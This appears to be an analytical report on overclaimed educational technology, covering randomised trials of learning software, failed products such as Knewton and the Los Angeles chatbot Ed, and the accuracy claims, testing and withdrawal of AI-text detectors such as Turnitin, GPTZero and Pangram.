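Congress ordered a national experiment to find out whether reading and mathematics software worked in ordinary schools. *Effectiveness of Reading and Mathematics Software Products* (Dynarski, Agodini and colleagues, 2007) reported the first year's results to Congress. If anything, the selection of products favoured the software, because companies had volunteered their products and the Department of Education, with the help of expert panels, chose 16 of them partly for their earlier evidence of effectiveness. Twelve of the 16 had won awards or been nominated for them.

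The trial covered 439 teachers in 132 schools, with 9,424 students tested in both autumn 2004 and spring 2005. Within each school, the researchers randomly chose which volunteer teachers would get a product. The others taught as usual and could use any software they already had. Vendors trained the chosen teachers, who then decided how much to use the product, as they would have after an ordinary purchase.

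| Subject and grade | Students | Average licence fee per student per year | Significant effect on test scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, first grade | 2,619 | $100 | No |
| Reading, fourth grade | 2,265 | $96 | No |
| Mathematics, sixth grade | 3,136 | $18 | No |
| Algebra | 1,404 | $15 | No |

In first grade, effect sizes ranged from −0.01 to 0.06, enough to move an average student up by at most two percentile points. One of the three algebra products was Cognitive Tutor Algebra, a step-based tutor, a type that had done very well in laboratory comparisons. However, Dynarski and colleagues reported results only for the three products together.

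Vendors could fairly object that students used the software for only about a tenth of lesson time. In fourth grade, the effects were larger where teachers reported more use, but this is weak evidence because those classes may have differed in other ways. Even if more use helps, a school that buys a product will probably use it about as much as these schools did.

Campuzano, Dynarski and colleagues followed up with a second year in *Effectiveness of Reading and Mathematics Software Products* (2009) and again found no significant difference in any of the four groups. According to Mathematica, which led the study, the effects did not change systematically as teachers gained experience. This weakens another possible excuse, that the teachers were new to the products. Of the ten products with individual results, only Leap Track, a fourth-grade reading program, produced a significant gain, and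 even that could be due to chance. If none of the ten had any effect, there would still be about a 22% chance of at least one showing a statistically significant gain at the usual threshold.

Nearly all the teachers in the first year said they would use the products again. They may have valued something the tests did not measure, since their students spent more time working on their own and less time listening to lectures. But their satisfaction shows that a product can fail to raise test scores without disappointing most of the teachers who use it. The second condition for lasting damage is that buyers find out a claim was wrong, and most of these teachers could not tell from their own classrooms.

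### Knewton and Lumosity

Knewton sold adaptive learning, in which software chooses each student's next lesson from their previous answers. In 2015 it launched a free tutoring platform for the public. Knewton's founder, Jose Ferreira, told NPR that the platform was "like a robot tutor in the sky that can semi-read your mind" and could work out a student's strengths and weaknesses "down to the percentile" (GBH, 2015). He also promised "the perfect bits of content", assembled using data from millions of other students (Education Week, 2015).

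The mind-reading claim is puffery, but a test could check the claim to measure strengths to the percentile. Michael Feldstein, an education consultant, had told NPR that Ferreira was selling snake oil, and he stood by the remark in a blog post, *Yes, I did say that Knewton is "selling snake oil"* (2015). Four years later the publisher Wiley bought what was left of Knewton. Inside Higher Ed described the company as "sold for parts" and reported that Wiley planned to use those parts in its low-cost digital courses.

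The sale doesn't show that overclaiming caused the company to fail, because companies fail for many reasons, even when their claims are honest. Wiley's plans also suggest that a careful buyer still saw some use for the technology without the promises.

Lumosity sold brain-training games to the public and advertised benefits at school, at work and in old age. According to the FTC, the company said that playing for 10 to 15 minutes, three or four times a week, could help people reach their "full potential in every aspect of life". Subscriptions ranged from $14.95 for a month to $299.95 for a lifetime. The company did not disclose that some of the customer testimonials on its website came from contests with prizes such as a free iPad.

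The company settled the FTC's charges in 2016. It paid $2 million of a $50 million judgment, with the rest suspended because of its finances, and agreed to have scientific evidence before making such claims again. It also had to tell subscribers on automatic renewal about the case and give them an easy way to cancel. The number who cancelled would be an unusually direct measure of how many customers leave after an overclaim, though some would have stopped playing anyway.

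### "Ed", the Los Angeles chatbot

The Los Angeles school district, the second largest in the United States, introduced a chatbot called Ed in March 2024. The superintendent, Alberto Carvalho, called Ed a "personal assistant to students". The district expected it to answer families' questions about grades and tests in several languages and to help improve academic results and attendance, according to *Lessons Learned About Bold Tech Initiatives From the LAUSD Chief’s Departure* (Peetz Stephens, Prothero and Vilcarino, 2026).

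A small Boston company, AllHere, was building the chatbot. Government Technology's *FBI Raids LAUSD Superintendent's Home in AI-Related Probe* (2026), a reprinted Los Angeles Times article, reports that AllHere had little experience with AI and was best known for automated messages, such as those sent when a student missed school. It had beaten two other bidders in a competition that district rules required a panel to score. The district and the company also planned to market the product to other school systems and share the proceeds, so the district had a stake in the chatbot's reputation as well as its performance.

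The rollout was to start with the district's 100 lowest-performing schools, according to LA School Report, but only a few schools tried the assistant, each with a sample of students and parents. By June 2024 AllHere had laid off most of its staff, and it filed for bankruptcy that September. The district had paid about $3 million of a planned $6 million. Officials said the district had received specific products and services for that money and had suffered no financial harm. Even if that is right, the district did not get the assistant Carvalho had described.

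In November 2024 federal prosecutors charged AllHere's founder, Joanna Smith-Griffin, with securities fraud, wire fraud and aggravated identity theft. The U.S. Attorney's Office for the Southern District of New York alleged in *CEO Of Artificial Intelligence Startup Company Charged With Defrauding Investors* that she had told investors the company took in $3.7 million in 2020, when the true figure was about $11,000. The allegations concern what she told investors and do not show that anyone lied to the district about what the chatbot could do. The FBI searched Carvalho's home and office in February 2026, and he resigned in June. He denied any wrongdoing, and prosecutors had not charged him at that point.

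Ed meets the first condition for lasting damage, and the second in an unusual way. The district stopped using the product mainly because its maker had collapsed. Nobody had measured whether Ed improved attendance or grades, so the failure provides little evidence about whether such an assistant could have worked.

### AI tutors in randomised trials

When von Hippel wrote in early 2024, nobody had published evidence on the effects of chatbot tutoring. He thought it rash to promise a gain of two standard deviations, warned that over-promising can lead to disappointment, and suggested aiming for a third of a standard deviation.

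*Tutor CoPilot*, by Wang, Ribeiro and colleagues, reported a large trial later that year. The product of that name suggests replies to human tutors during online lessons. The trial involved 900 tutors and 1,800 students. Students whose tutors had the assistant were 4 percentage points more likely to master a topic, and the gain was 9 points for students of the lower-rated tutors. This was a good result for an assistant that cost about $20 per tutor per year. But a 4-point gain is equivalent to roughly a tenth of a standard deviation, or a twentieth of Bloom's figure, and is too small to advertise well.

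Chatbots that students use directly can harm their learning. In *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning*, Bastani and colleagues (2025) ran an experiment with nearly a thousand high-school students in Turkey, some of whom had AI help with mathematics practice. Students who used an ordinary chatbot solved 48% more of the practice problems correctly than students without one, but did 17% worse on a later exam taken without the chatbot. A second version, which gave hints that teachers had helped to design, raised practice scores by 127% and left exam scores about the same as without AI. A teacher who saw only the practice sessions would have judged both products very successful.

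These trials are better evidence than most sellers offer, but they do not show that learning software has improved since 2007. Mastery of a topic at the end of a lesson is a much narrower measure than the standardised tests in the federal trial, and narrow tests tend to show larger effects. Some individual tools look promising, but the products as a group therefore still lack independent evidence of improvement on comparable material, which is the third condition.

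### Whether disappointed schools stop buying

On 2 September 2026, the Los Angeles Unified School District announced a one-year moratorium on students' use of generative AI on district devices, which affects an estimated 378,000 students. *LAUSD restricts all students from using AI tools* (Merod, 2026) reports that the district is reviewing its AI policies in the meantime. The moratorium applies to good and bad tools alike, so it might look like a clear case of a disappointed buyer turning against a whole category.

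According to prosecutors, AllHere falsely told investors that New York City's education department was a customer. Yet Mills Rodrigo (2026), in *America's Two Largest School Districts Impose AI Moratoriums*, reports that New York announced its own AI restrictions on the same day as Los Angeles. It banned AI tools for students up to eighth grade and allowed high schools a limited set of approved ones. It had also paused software purchases over the summer. If a district that never bought Ed did much the same as one that did, the chatbot's failure was probably not the main reason for Los Angeles's restrictions.

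Parents and teachers had campaigned for restrictions in both cities. One New York teacher told Mills Rodrigo that she worried about teenagers' mental health and their use of chatbots as free therapy. Better evidence of learning gains would not address that worry. Peetz Stephens and colleagues suggested that events in Los Angeles could add to the backlash against technology in schools. This is plausible, but they did not measure the effect.

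School bans can also be short. Both districts blocked ChatGPT within weeks of its release in late 2022, and both had eased the bans by August 2023. Mills Rodrigo expects organised opposition if they try to reverse course again, so this round of bans may last longer.

Earlier disappointments did not stop districts from buying. In 2013 the Los Angeles school district promised every student an iPad. The rollout was slow, classrooms made little use of the devices, and the FBI investigated how the district had awarded the contracts, though no charges followed. About ten years later the same district signed up for Ed. It had a new superintendent by then. The hot stove effect depends on buyers remembering a bad experience, and an institution may forget one when its leaders change every few years.

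Chicago's experience was more encouraging. Between 2008 and 2012, Chicago and three other large school districts paid $1,100 to $2,000 per eligible student for private tutoring. Research cited in *Two-Sigma Tutoring* found a benefit only in Chicago, of 0.06 standard deviations. Some of Chicago's most disadvantaged high schools then tried another provider, Saga Education, which cost $3,500 to $4,300 per student and raised mathematics scores by 0.16 to 0.37 standard deviations. The tutors were human, but the case shows that schools can pay more for a better service after a poor one.

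None of these cases isolates the effect of earlier overclaims on later purchases. They give more support to a different worry, that schools buy too readily. Careless buying also harms honest sellers, because a company that pays for a trial and reports a gain of 0.1 standard deviations has to compete with one that has tested nothing and promises a gain of two.

### Evidence tiers and small pilots

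American law tries to make buyers more careful. The Every Student Succeeds Act of 2015, which governs federal funding for schools, sorts evidence into four tiers:

| Tier | What the seller or school must be able to show |
|---|---|
| 1, strong | A significant benefit in at least one well-designed randomised experiment |
| 2, moderate | A significant benefit in at least one well-designed study with a comparison group that was not randomly assigned |
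| 3, promising | A significant benefit in at least one study that finds a correlation and adjusts for differences between users and non-users |
| 4, rationale | Good reasons from research to expect a benefit, and continuing efforts to measure it |

Schools may spend the federal money set aside for improving low-performing schools only on measures in the first three tiers of evidence. For other federal money, the fourth tier is often enough, and the Act sets no evidence test for what a district buys with its own money. Nearly any seller can reach the fourth tier by citing research on tutoring in general and promising to study its own product.

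Even the top tier requires only one favourable experiment. If a seller ran 20 independent trials of a useless product, there would be about a 40% chance that at least one showed a significant benefit by luck, and the disappointing results from the other trials would not in themselves disqualify the product.

The tiers also have no effect unless buyers ask about them. A senior Los Angeles official later said that the district was not alone in being fooled by AllHere, and pointed to favourable press coverage of the company and its founder. New York's restrictions may not fix this either. Campaigners there complained that the new policy lacks metrics for evaluating AI tools. Without metrics, the city will find it hard to decide which products to allow back.

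Natalie Milman, a professor of educational technology, advised districts in the article by Peetz Stephens and colleagues to try a tool with a small group before buying it for everyone. A pilot of that kind would show whether students can log in and whether teachers like the product. It is much less likely to show whether students learn more. The number of students needed depends on the size of the effect:

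| True effect size | Students needed in each group for an 80% chance of detecting it |
|---|---|
| 2.0 (Bloom's claim) | about 5 |
| 0.76 (step-based software in VanLehn's review) | about 28 |
| 0.33 (von Hippel's target) | about 145 |
| 0.10 (roughly the gain from Tutor CoPilot) | about 1,570 |

These figures assume that the school randomly assigns individual students. If it assigns whole classes, it will need more students, though a pretest can reduce the number. A district that expected a two-sigma gain would think two classes of 25 more than enough. If the product's true effect were a third of a standard deviation, as good as most human tutoring, that pilot would show no significant benefit about four times in five, and the district would probably return the product.

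## AI-text detectors, 2022 to mid-2025: accuracy claims and the first withdrawals

Schools also bought software to catch cheating. After OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, teachers wanted to know which essays were AI-generated, and dozens of products for identifying them soon appeared. By the end of 2023, several universities had given up on detectors.

### How the early detectors worked

Many early detectors used a language model to measure how predictable a text was. The model estimates how likely each possible next word is. Chatbots mostly produce likely words, so a text full of them is some evidence that a chatbot wrote it.

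The usual measure is perplexity. If p₁ to pₙ are the probabilities that the model gave to each of a text's n words, then:

perplexity = 1 / (p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ)^(1/n)

A perplexity of 6 means that the average word was about as hard to guess as the roll of a die.

Suppose two students complete the sentence "I like my city because it is". One is still learning English and writes "very beautiful". The other writes "mostly stairs". With invented probabilities, the calculation might look like this:

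| Ending | Chance of first word | Chance of second word | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| very beautiful | 1 in 4 | 1 in 9 | √(4 × 9) = 6 |
| mostly stairs | 1 in 100 | 1 in 10,000 | √(100 × 10,000) = 1,000 |

Edward Tian created the detector GPTZero as a student at Princeton. It measured "perplexity", or how unpredictable a text is to a language model. As a rough guide, Tian's *Perplexity, burstiness, and statistical AI detection* says that a text with a perplexity above 85 is more likely than not to come from a person. A detector looks at hundreds of words, so one plain phrase hardly matters, but someone who writes plainly throughout will get a low score, and their work can look like a chatbot's. GPTZero also measured "burstiness", or how much predictability varies across a document, on the theory that people vary their writing more than models do.

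Familiar or formal writing causes the same problem. Ars Technica's *Why AI detectors think the US Constitution was written by AI* (2023) reported that GPTZero judged a section of the Constitution "likely to be written entirely by AI". Tian explained that the Constitution appears many times in language models' training data, so they learn to produce similar text. The error is obvious in this case, but a teacher could easily accept the same error about a dull essay that a student wrote honestly.

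Other developers trained models to distinguish human from AI writing using examples of both. GPTZero switched to a method of this kind in autumn 2023. Such detectors can use features of the text besides its predictability, but they may fail on writing that differs from their training examples.

### OpenAI's poor figures and Turnitin's good ones

OpenAI released a detector of the second kind in January 2023 and was frank about its weaknesses, so this was not a case of overclaiming. OpenAI's *New AI classifier for indicating AI-written text* (2023) reported that it caught 26% of AI-written text and wrongly flagged 9% of human text. If 100 of every 1,000 essays were AI-written, a detector with those error rates would flag 26 of them and 81 human-written ones, so about three in four flags would be wrong. OpenAI also warned that the classifier was sometimes extremely confident in a wrong answer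 about text unlike its training data. OpenAI withdrew the tool on 20 July 2023 because of its "low rate of accuracy".

Turnitin reported much better figures. Turnitin (2023) announced in February that, in lab tests, its detector identified 97% of text by ChatGPT and GPT-3 and wrongly flagged fewer than one human text in 100. When it launched the detector in April, Turnitin advertised "98 percent confidence" and offered it to more than 10,700 institutions through software they already used. Its chief product officer, Annie Chechitelli, wrote in *Understanding false positives within our AI writing detection capabilities*, "If we say there's AI writing, we're very sure there is." The company also urged caution. One of its scientists told teachers to take the predictions "with a big grain of salt", and the University of Kansas' *Why you should use caution with AI detectors* praised the company's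 guidance.

Seven weeks after the launch, Turnitin wrote that "real-world use is yielding different results from our lab". It had run 800,000 academic papers from before ChatGPT through the detector and found more false positives among papers that scored below 20% AI writing. It now claimed a false positive rate below 1% only for scores above 20%. Lower scores would carry an asterisk, and the minimum length for a paper rose from 150 to 300 words. Higher Ed Dive pointed out that Turnitin did not disclose the false positive rate for low scores. The company later stopped reporting scores below 20%, according to a statement in Times Higher Education's *'Inconsistent' AI detection 'should prompt assessment rethink'*.

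Turnitin also published a "sentence-level false positive rate" of about 4%, meaning that people had written about four of every 100 sentences the detector highlighted. This is the share of flags that are wrong, whereas a false positive rate is the share of human-written text that gets flagged. The two can differ greatly, and a teacher who saw 1% and 4% side by side could hardly have guessed that they measured different things.

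In the company's usage data, 9.6% of submissions had scored above 20% by mid-May, or 96 in every 1,000. If the detector wrongly flagged close to 1% of human papers, nearly ten of those 96 would have been written entirely by students. About one flag in ten would then be false, even though the company's claim would be true. A teacher who took "98 percent confidence" to mean that 98 in 100 flags were right would have been misled.

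Turnitin overclaimed at launch, since it had only laboratory evidence for its claim about student writing. Its case was milder than many because it looked for the error and published a correction within two months.

### What outside testers found in 2023

A Washington Post columnist tested Turnitin's detector on 16 samples before its launch. According to EdWeek Market Brief's *Turnitin Latest Company to Debut AI-Writing Detection Tool*, the detector got six right, seven partly wrong and three wrong, and one of its failures was to flag a student's own work as AI-written.

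Weber-Wulff, Anohina-Naumeca and colleagues (2023), in *Testing of Detection Tools for AI-Generated Text*, compared 14 detectors on the same 54 texts. Nine academics each supplied six: one they wrote in English, one they wrote in another language and put through translation software, two by ChatGPT, one by ChatGPT that they edited by hand, and one by ChatGPT that they put through a paraphrasing tool. None of the human texts had ever been online, so no language model could have trained on them. Results for six of the detectors were:

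| Detector | Fully correct, of 54 texts | Human texts wrongly flagged, of 18 | AI texts missed, of 36 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Turnitin | 41 | 0 | 10 |
| Compilatio | 40 | 0 | 11 |
| Go Winston | 36 | 0 | 12 |
| GPTZero | 29 | 9 | 3 |
| OpenAI | 29 | 0 | 16 |
| Content at Scale | 18 | 0 | 36 |

None of the detectors tested reached 80% accuracy. Compilatio, Go Winston, GPTZero and Content at Scale each claimed to have the best product on the market, but they finished second, fifth, joint eighth and last respectively. On average, the detectors fully recognised about two-thirds of the unaltered ChatGPT texts, but only 30% of the hand-edited ones and 15% of the paraphrased ones.

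Tian had said in Tech & Learning's *What is GPTZero?* that GPTZero could detect ChatGPT's work more than 98% of the time. In this test it caught 17 of the 18 unaltered ChatGPT texts, close to that rate, but it also flagged half of the human texts. Six of its nine false positives were translated texts, and it is debatable whether those were errors, since a machine had chosen the English words. The other three were ordinary English prose.

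Turnitin classified all 18 human texts correctly, but that sample is too small to rule out a substantial false-positive rate. A detector that wrongly flagged 15% of human writing would have about a 5% chance of the same result. Turnitin had also volunteered access to the researchers, who cautioned that the company knew it was being tested. Bloomberg's *Do AI Detectors Work?* reports that Turnitin later declined to make its service available for Bloomberg's test.

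*GPT detectors are biased against non-native English writers* (Liang, Yuksekgonul and colleagues, 2023) reported the most influential test. It ran seven detectors on 91 essays for the TOEFL, an English test for non-native speakers, and on 88 essays by American eighth-graders. The TOEFL essays came from a Chinese educational forum and dated from 2020 or earlier. On average, the detectors wrongly flagged 61% of them as AI-written, compared with 5% of the American essays. Eighteen of the TOEFL essays were flagged by all seven detectors, and 89 by at least one.

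The 18 essays that every detector flagged had significantly lower perplexity than the rest, as the "very beautiful" example suggests. Liang and colleagues then asked ChatGPT to make the TOEFL essays' vocabulary sound more like a native speaker's, and the average share flagged fell from 61% to 12%. When ChatGPT simplified the American essays, the share flagged rose from 5% to 57%. Those flags were not clearly mistakes, since a chatbot had reworded the essays. But ChatGPT had reworded the TOEFL essays too, and the detectors flagged the plainer prose far more often.

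Liang and colleagues called this a pilot study with relatively small samples. The two groups of writers also differed in age and writing task, so language may not explain the whole gap. Most of the detectors tested relied on GPT-2, a language model from 2019, and Turnitin's detector was not tested. The study is strong evidence against the perplexity-based detectors of March 2023, but much weaker evidence about products that use other methods.

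### Workado's 98%

Content at Scale, the detector that missed all 36 AI texts, belonged to the company that later became Workado. The company soon advertised 98.3% accuracy, a figure that seems to have begun as an honest result from two Norwegian students.

For their bachelor's thesis, *Machine-generated text-detection by fine-tuning of language models*, Sivesind and Winje trained several detectors and published them for anyone to use. One of these, *roberta-academic-detector* (2023), was trained only on abstracts of research papers, half written by people and half by ChatGPT. The students reported that it was 98.2% accurate "in-domain", meaning on the kind of text it was trained on. The model's edit history dates from May 2023, so the product that Weber-Wulff and colleagues had tested in March probably ran on something else.

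Workado used the students' model in its own product. The FTC's complaint, *In the Matter of Workado, LLC*, alleges that the company neither trained the model nor tested it on the marketing copy that customers typically submitted. Workado advertised 98% accuracy on text from ChatGPT, GPT-4, Claude and Bard, and said the model had been trained on blog posts, Wikipedia and essays. From September 2023 to August 2024, it sold unlimited use for $49 a month.

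The students had also published results for other kinds of text, which were much worse:

| | Research abstracts | Non-academic text |
|---|---|---|
| Overall accuracy | 98.2% | 74.5% at best |
| Share of AI-written text caught | 99.7% | 53.2% |

The 53% that the FTC called accuracy in its announcement is therefore only the share of AI-written text that the model caught. The agency's consumer protection director said the product "did no better than a coin toss", but a coin toss would also have flagged half of the human texts. If people wrote half of the texts in the non-academic test and both figures come from that test, the model wrongly flagged only about 4% of the human texts, and most of its errors were AI texts it missed.

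Those misses mattered because many customers were marketers who used AI to write and wanted to know whether anyone could tell. Workado warned them that search engines might penalise AI text and offered to turn theirs into "undetectable AI content". A customer whose AI-written page passed the check might wrongly conclude that other detectors would pass it too.

Workado repeated the students' figure but dropped the qualifier "in-domain", which turned it into an overclaim. Turnitin had made a smaller version of the same mistake when it applied a laboratory result to real coursework.

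The FTC announced its complaint and a proposed settlement in April 2025, and commissioners approved the final order 3–0 that August. Crowell & Moring's *FTC Cracks Down on AI Model's AI Detection Claims* (2025) reports that the settlement included no payment. Workado must have evidence for any future claim, post a description of it on its website within a day of making the claim, and email eligible customers about the case. The order generally lasts 20 years, according to the FTC's *Workado, LLC, f/k/a Content at Scale AI; Analysis of Proposed Consent Order* (2025). The disputed advertisements ran from at least November 2022 until June 2024, so the order came more than a year after they stopped. The case clearly meets the first condition for lasting damage, but the FTC's documents do not show how many customers left.

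### Vanderbilt's 750 papers

Universities acted before regulators did. In August 2023, Vanderbilt University's *Guidance on AI Detection and Why We're Disabling Turnitin's AI Detector* applied Turnitin's claimed 1% false positive rate to the 75,000 papers the university had submitted to Turnitin in 2022. At that rate, the detector could have wrongly flagged around 750 of them.

The calculation treats all 75,000 papers as human work, which is reasonable because ChatGPT appeared only at the end of November that year. The true number of false positives might have been smaller, because Turnitin had claimed a rate below 1%, or larger, because by then the claim no longer covered papers that scored under 20%.

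The risk of a false flag also grows with each paper a student submits. At a 1% false-positive rate, a student who hands in 40 papers during a degree has a 33% chance of at least one false flag, if the errors are independent. The errors probably aren't independent, though. If a detector reacts to a plain style, it will repeatedly flag a few students and never flag most of the others.

A university has good reason to consider a false accusation worse than a missed case. Penalties for cheating range from a failing grade to expulsion, and even a student who is cleared can suffer. Ars Technica described one who had panic attacks while preparing a defence, before the honour board found no evidence of cheating. A missed case is unfair to honest classmates, as Weber-Wulff and colleagues stress, but that harm is spread among many people, and a teacher may still catch the cheating student in an exam.

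Accused students also have little evidence to dispute. When a plagiarism checker finds copied text, both sides can compare it with the source, but an AI-text detector gives only a score. Weber-Wulff and colleagues therefore concluded that a detector's report could not be the sole basis for a charge.

How strongly this counts against a detector depends on its error rates and on how common cheating is. The following table assumes 10,000 papers and a detector that catches 80% of those written by AI:

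| AI-written papers | False positive rate | Caught | Wrongly flagged | Caught per false flag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1% | 800 | 90 | 9 |
| 200 | 1% | 160 | 98 | 1.6 |
| 1,000 | 0.1% | 800 | 9 | 89 |
| 200 | 0.1% | 160 | 10 | 16 |

If every flag led to an accusation, a university that considered a false accusation ten times as bad as a missed case would reject the detector at a 1% false positive rate but accept it at 0.1%, whichever number of AI-written papers it expected. Careful teachers would use a flag only to start a conversation, as Turnitin would say they should, and each false flag would then do less harm. But Weber-Wulff and colleagues wrote that, in their experience, a large group of academics simply believed the results.

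### Who withdrew, and what they ruled out

Some universities doubted only Turnitin's product, or doubted it only for the time being. Colorado State University complained in *Why you can't find Turnitin's AI Writing Detection tool* that instructors could not turn the score off and that the university had to work to Turnitin's timetable. The university left the decision to a faculty-led review. Baylor University said in *Turnitin AI Expiration* (2023) that the feature would lapse at the end of December because there was too much uncertainty, much of it about accuracy, to keep it "at this time". Either university could later have adopted a better detector without contradicting itself.

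Vanderbilt went further and objected to AI detectors in general, writing, "we do not believe that AI detection software is an effective tool". It thought detection might be impossible and would get harder as AI improved. It would also worry about giving students' work to another company, even one that claimed higher accuracy. It also complained that Turnitin had switched its detector on with less than 24 hours' notice and would not explain how it worked.

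Vanderbilt based part of its case against Turnitin on other companies' products. It pointed to the research on non-native writers, which had not tested Turnitin, and mentioned that other detector companies had closed or changed their business, citing a report on OpenAI's withdrawal. This is an example of collective reputation, but the inference was also sensible, because Turnitin disclosed so little about its method that a buyer could not tell whether it shared its rivals' faults.

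Montclair State University's *Automatic Detection of AI Writing* explains that the university stopped using Turnitin's detector in November 2023 because of false positives and because nobody could guarantee that AI detection was valid, a reason that applies to any detector. Montclair State also noted that Vanderbilt, Michigan State, Northwestern and the University of Texas at Austin had made similar decisions, and that Turnitin had acknowledged that its error rate might be higher than it first suggested. Turnitin's correction became a reason to drop its product. Sellers who expect this reaction have less incentive to publish corrections, although they would have less to correct if they gave cautious figures at the start.

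By December 2024, Virginia Tech had decided not to provide any AI detection software. In *Comparing Notes*, a post on a forum for university technology staff, Pike (2024) attributed the decision to "demonstrated unreliability" and the consequences of false positives. Pike knew of several universities with the same policy and many that still offered a detector, often Turnitin's, with warnings about its limits.

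The universities that withdrew were a minority, at least at first. Chechitelli said in July 2023 that almost 98% of institutions using Turnitin had enabled the detector, according to THE Journal's *Turnitin AI Detection Rates for 65M Papers Illustrate Pervasiveness in Student Work* (2023). The figure overstates uptake, because Turnitin had turned the feature on for its customers and, according to Vanderbilt, gave them no way to disable it at launch. It also does not show how many teachers acted on the scores. *Generative Artificial Intelligence in Higher Education* (2024), an analysis of university policies, found that many institutions that mentioned detectors warned instructors that the tools were unreliable.

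In 2025 the University of Cape Town announced that it would disable Turnitin's detector too. Sioux McKenna and Neil Kramm of Rhodes University welcomed the decision in Daily Maverick's *Turning off AI detection software is the right call for SA universities*. They objected to false positives, to making students prove their innocence, and to the suspicion that detection creates between students and teachers. They wrote that the future of academic integrity lay in better education about it, not in better detection software.

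A lower error rate would weaken McKenna and Kramm's first objection but would not answer the others, so a university that shared their objections could keep refusing much better detectors even if it had no lingering distrust. Vanderbilt mainly argued that detection would become harder as AI improved, a forecast that later tests could disprove.

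## AI-text detectors after they improved, 2025 to 2026

By 2026 the best detectors almost never flagged text written before ChatGPT, although they still missed a good deal of AI text. In 2025 and 2026 several more universities switched their detectors off, while publishers, a large AI conference and the newsletter platform Substack started using newer ones. Because the dates of both the improvement and the refusals are known, this case comes closer than the others to a direct test of whether distrust lingers after tools improve.

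### How newer detectors learn from false positives

Newer detectors learn partly from their own mistakes. Emi and Spero (2024), in *Technical Report on the Pangram AI-Generated Text Classifier*, describe how they trained the detector that their company sells:

1. They collected human texts and had language models write a "mirror" of each one, closely matching its content.
2. They trained a neural network to tell the originals from the mirrors.
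3. They ran the network on a much larger pool of human texts and picked out the ones it wrongly flagged.
4. They added those texts to the training set, along with new AI mirrors of them, and trained the network again.

The mirrors keep the network from relying on subject or genre to classify texts. If all its human examples were film reviews and all its AI examples were history essays, it could score well just by recognising history essays. Looking for false positives also saves money, because most texts are easy to classify and writing mirrors for tens of millions of them would cost too much.

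The method directly addresses the worst fault of the early detectors. If the network flags a plainly written essay by someone still learning English, that essay goes back into training labeled "human", next to an AI essay on the same subject. But this only helps with kinds of writing that are in the pool. Emi and Spero also searched only for false positives, not misses, which may be one reason later tests found many more misses.

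### What independent tests found

Jabarian and Imas took their 1,992 human passages from before 2020. About half were excerpts from novels, and the rest were news articles, blog posts, reviews and résumés. Four language models, including GPT-4.1 and Claude Opus 4, each wrote a matching set. With every detector set to flag passages that scored at least 0.5 out of 1, the results were:

| Detector | Human passages wrongly flagged | AI passages missed, depending on the model |
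|---|---|---|
| Pangram | 0.0% | 1.3% to 2.7% |
| Originality.ai | 0.1% | 2.7% to 37.3% |
| GPTZero | 0.7% | 0.3% to 2.9% |
| RoBERTa (free) | 95.0% | 0.5% to 1.8% |

The free detector, trained on output from the 2019 model GPT-2, flagged nearly everything. A teacher who tried only that one would reasonably conclude that detection does not work.

Pangram's near-perfect results in the study come from a more generous comparison, in which Jabarian and Imas chose, for each detector and type of text, the threshold that worked best on these same passages. Pangram's thresholds ranged from 0.002 for restaurant reviews to 1 for novels. A university could not choose thresholds this way for its students' essays, because it does not know which ones AI wrote. The figures in the table are therefore a better guide to everyday use.

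Jabarian and Imas propose that buyers compare detectors by first setting a "policy cap", the highest error rate they will accept. Suppose a university will accept five false flags per 1,000 human essays. It runs 1,000 essays that it knows to be human through a detector and sets the threshold so that only the five highest-scoring essays exceed it. It then runs AI-written essays through the detector and counts the misses. It repeats this with each rival and picks the detector that misses the fewest. This method works even though a score of 0.9 can mean different things on different detectors, and it makes the buyer decide in advance how much a false accusation matters. At a cap of 0.5%, only Pangram still caught nearly all the AI text.

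But a 0.5% cap on false positives may not be strict enough. A university that checks 150,000 papers a term could falsely flag about 750 of them without exceeding the cap. Jabarian and Imas also tried a cap of 0.01%, though 1,992 human passages are far too few to confirm a rate of one in 10,000.

Epoch AI ran a test with newer models in June 2026. The human passages came from 99 well-known bloggers, fiction writers and scientists, and were all published before 2022. Three AI models wrote some passages from basic requests such as "Write a short story about a lost dog". For the rest, they were shown five passages by one of the human writers and told to imitate the style.

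| Detector | Human passages wrongly flagged, of 495 | Basic AI passages missed, of 297 | Imitations missed, of 297 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pangram | 0 | 0 | 30 (10%) |
| GPTZero | 0 | 2 (1%) | 32 (11%) |
| Originality.ai | 19 (4%) | 1 (under 1%) | 53 (18%) |

Sixteen of Originality.ai's 19 false positives were on works of fiction. All three detectors did worst on imitations of scientific writing, missing about a quarter or more of them, and Pangram missed 16 of the 33 that Google's Gemini wrote. Imitation takes little skill, since a student could paste five old essays into a chatbot and ask for a sixth.

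The result also seems to hold for younger writers, who may write differently from well-known authors. *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized* (2026) tested GPTZero and Pangram on essays that applicants had submitted before ChatGPT's release and found very low false positive rates for both. The rates were much higher when the researchers also counted "Mixed" verdicts as flags. In *Synthetic Sources* (2026), a smaller check, neither detector made an error on 200 human and 200 AI texts.

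GPTZero wrongly flagged half of the human-written texts in the 2023 comparison by Weber-Wulff and colleagues, but none of the 495 in Epoch AI's later test. The two tests used different texts, and most of the earlier errors were on machine translations, but the choice of texts is unlikely to explain so large a change. AI-text detectors as a group therefore meet the third condition for lasting damage, which is independent evidence that the tools have improved.

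The tests by Jabarian and Imas and by Epoch AI have two gaps that matter for universities. They did not include Turnitin's detector. They also did not compare native with non-native writers of English, so they do not show whether the newer detectors share the earlier detectors' bias against non-native writers.

### New AI models can undo a good result

In *Large Language Model Turnover Undermines Screening for Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Scientific Writing*, Nakajima and Mizuno (2026) measured how well detectors work as AI companies release new models. They had 23 models, released between June 2023 and August 2026, rewrite 4,000 old abstracts from a scientific journal. They then trained their own detectors, each set to flag 1% of human-written abstracts. Detectors trained only on rewrites by a company's earlier models usually recognised those by its next one. But they caught only 27%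 of the rewrites by GPT-5 and 4% of those by Meta's Muse-Glimmer. These two models also differed most from their predecessors in vocabulary.

Nakajima and Mizuno also tested Pangram. It wrongly flagged one of 5,000 human abstracts, and it missed 6.5% of the rewrites by GPT-5 and 80% of those by Muse-Glimmer. Vanderbilt's prediction that detection would get harder was partly right, since a new model can evade a good detector. But Pangram's misses did not increase steadily with newer models, and GPT-5's rewrites were among the easiest to catch. Detectors also change quickly. The company retired the tested version on 30 September 2026, soon after Nakajima and Mizuno finished testing it.

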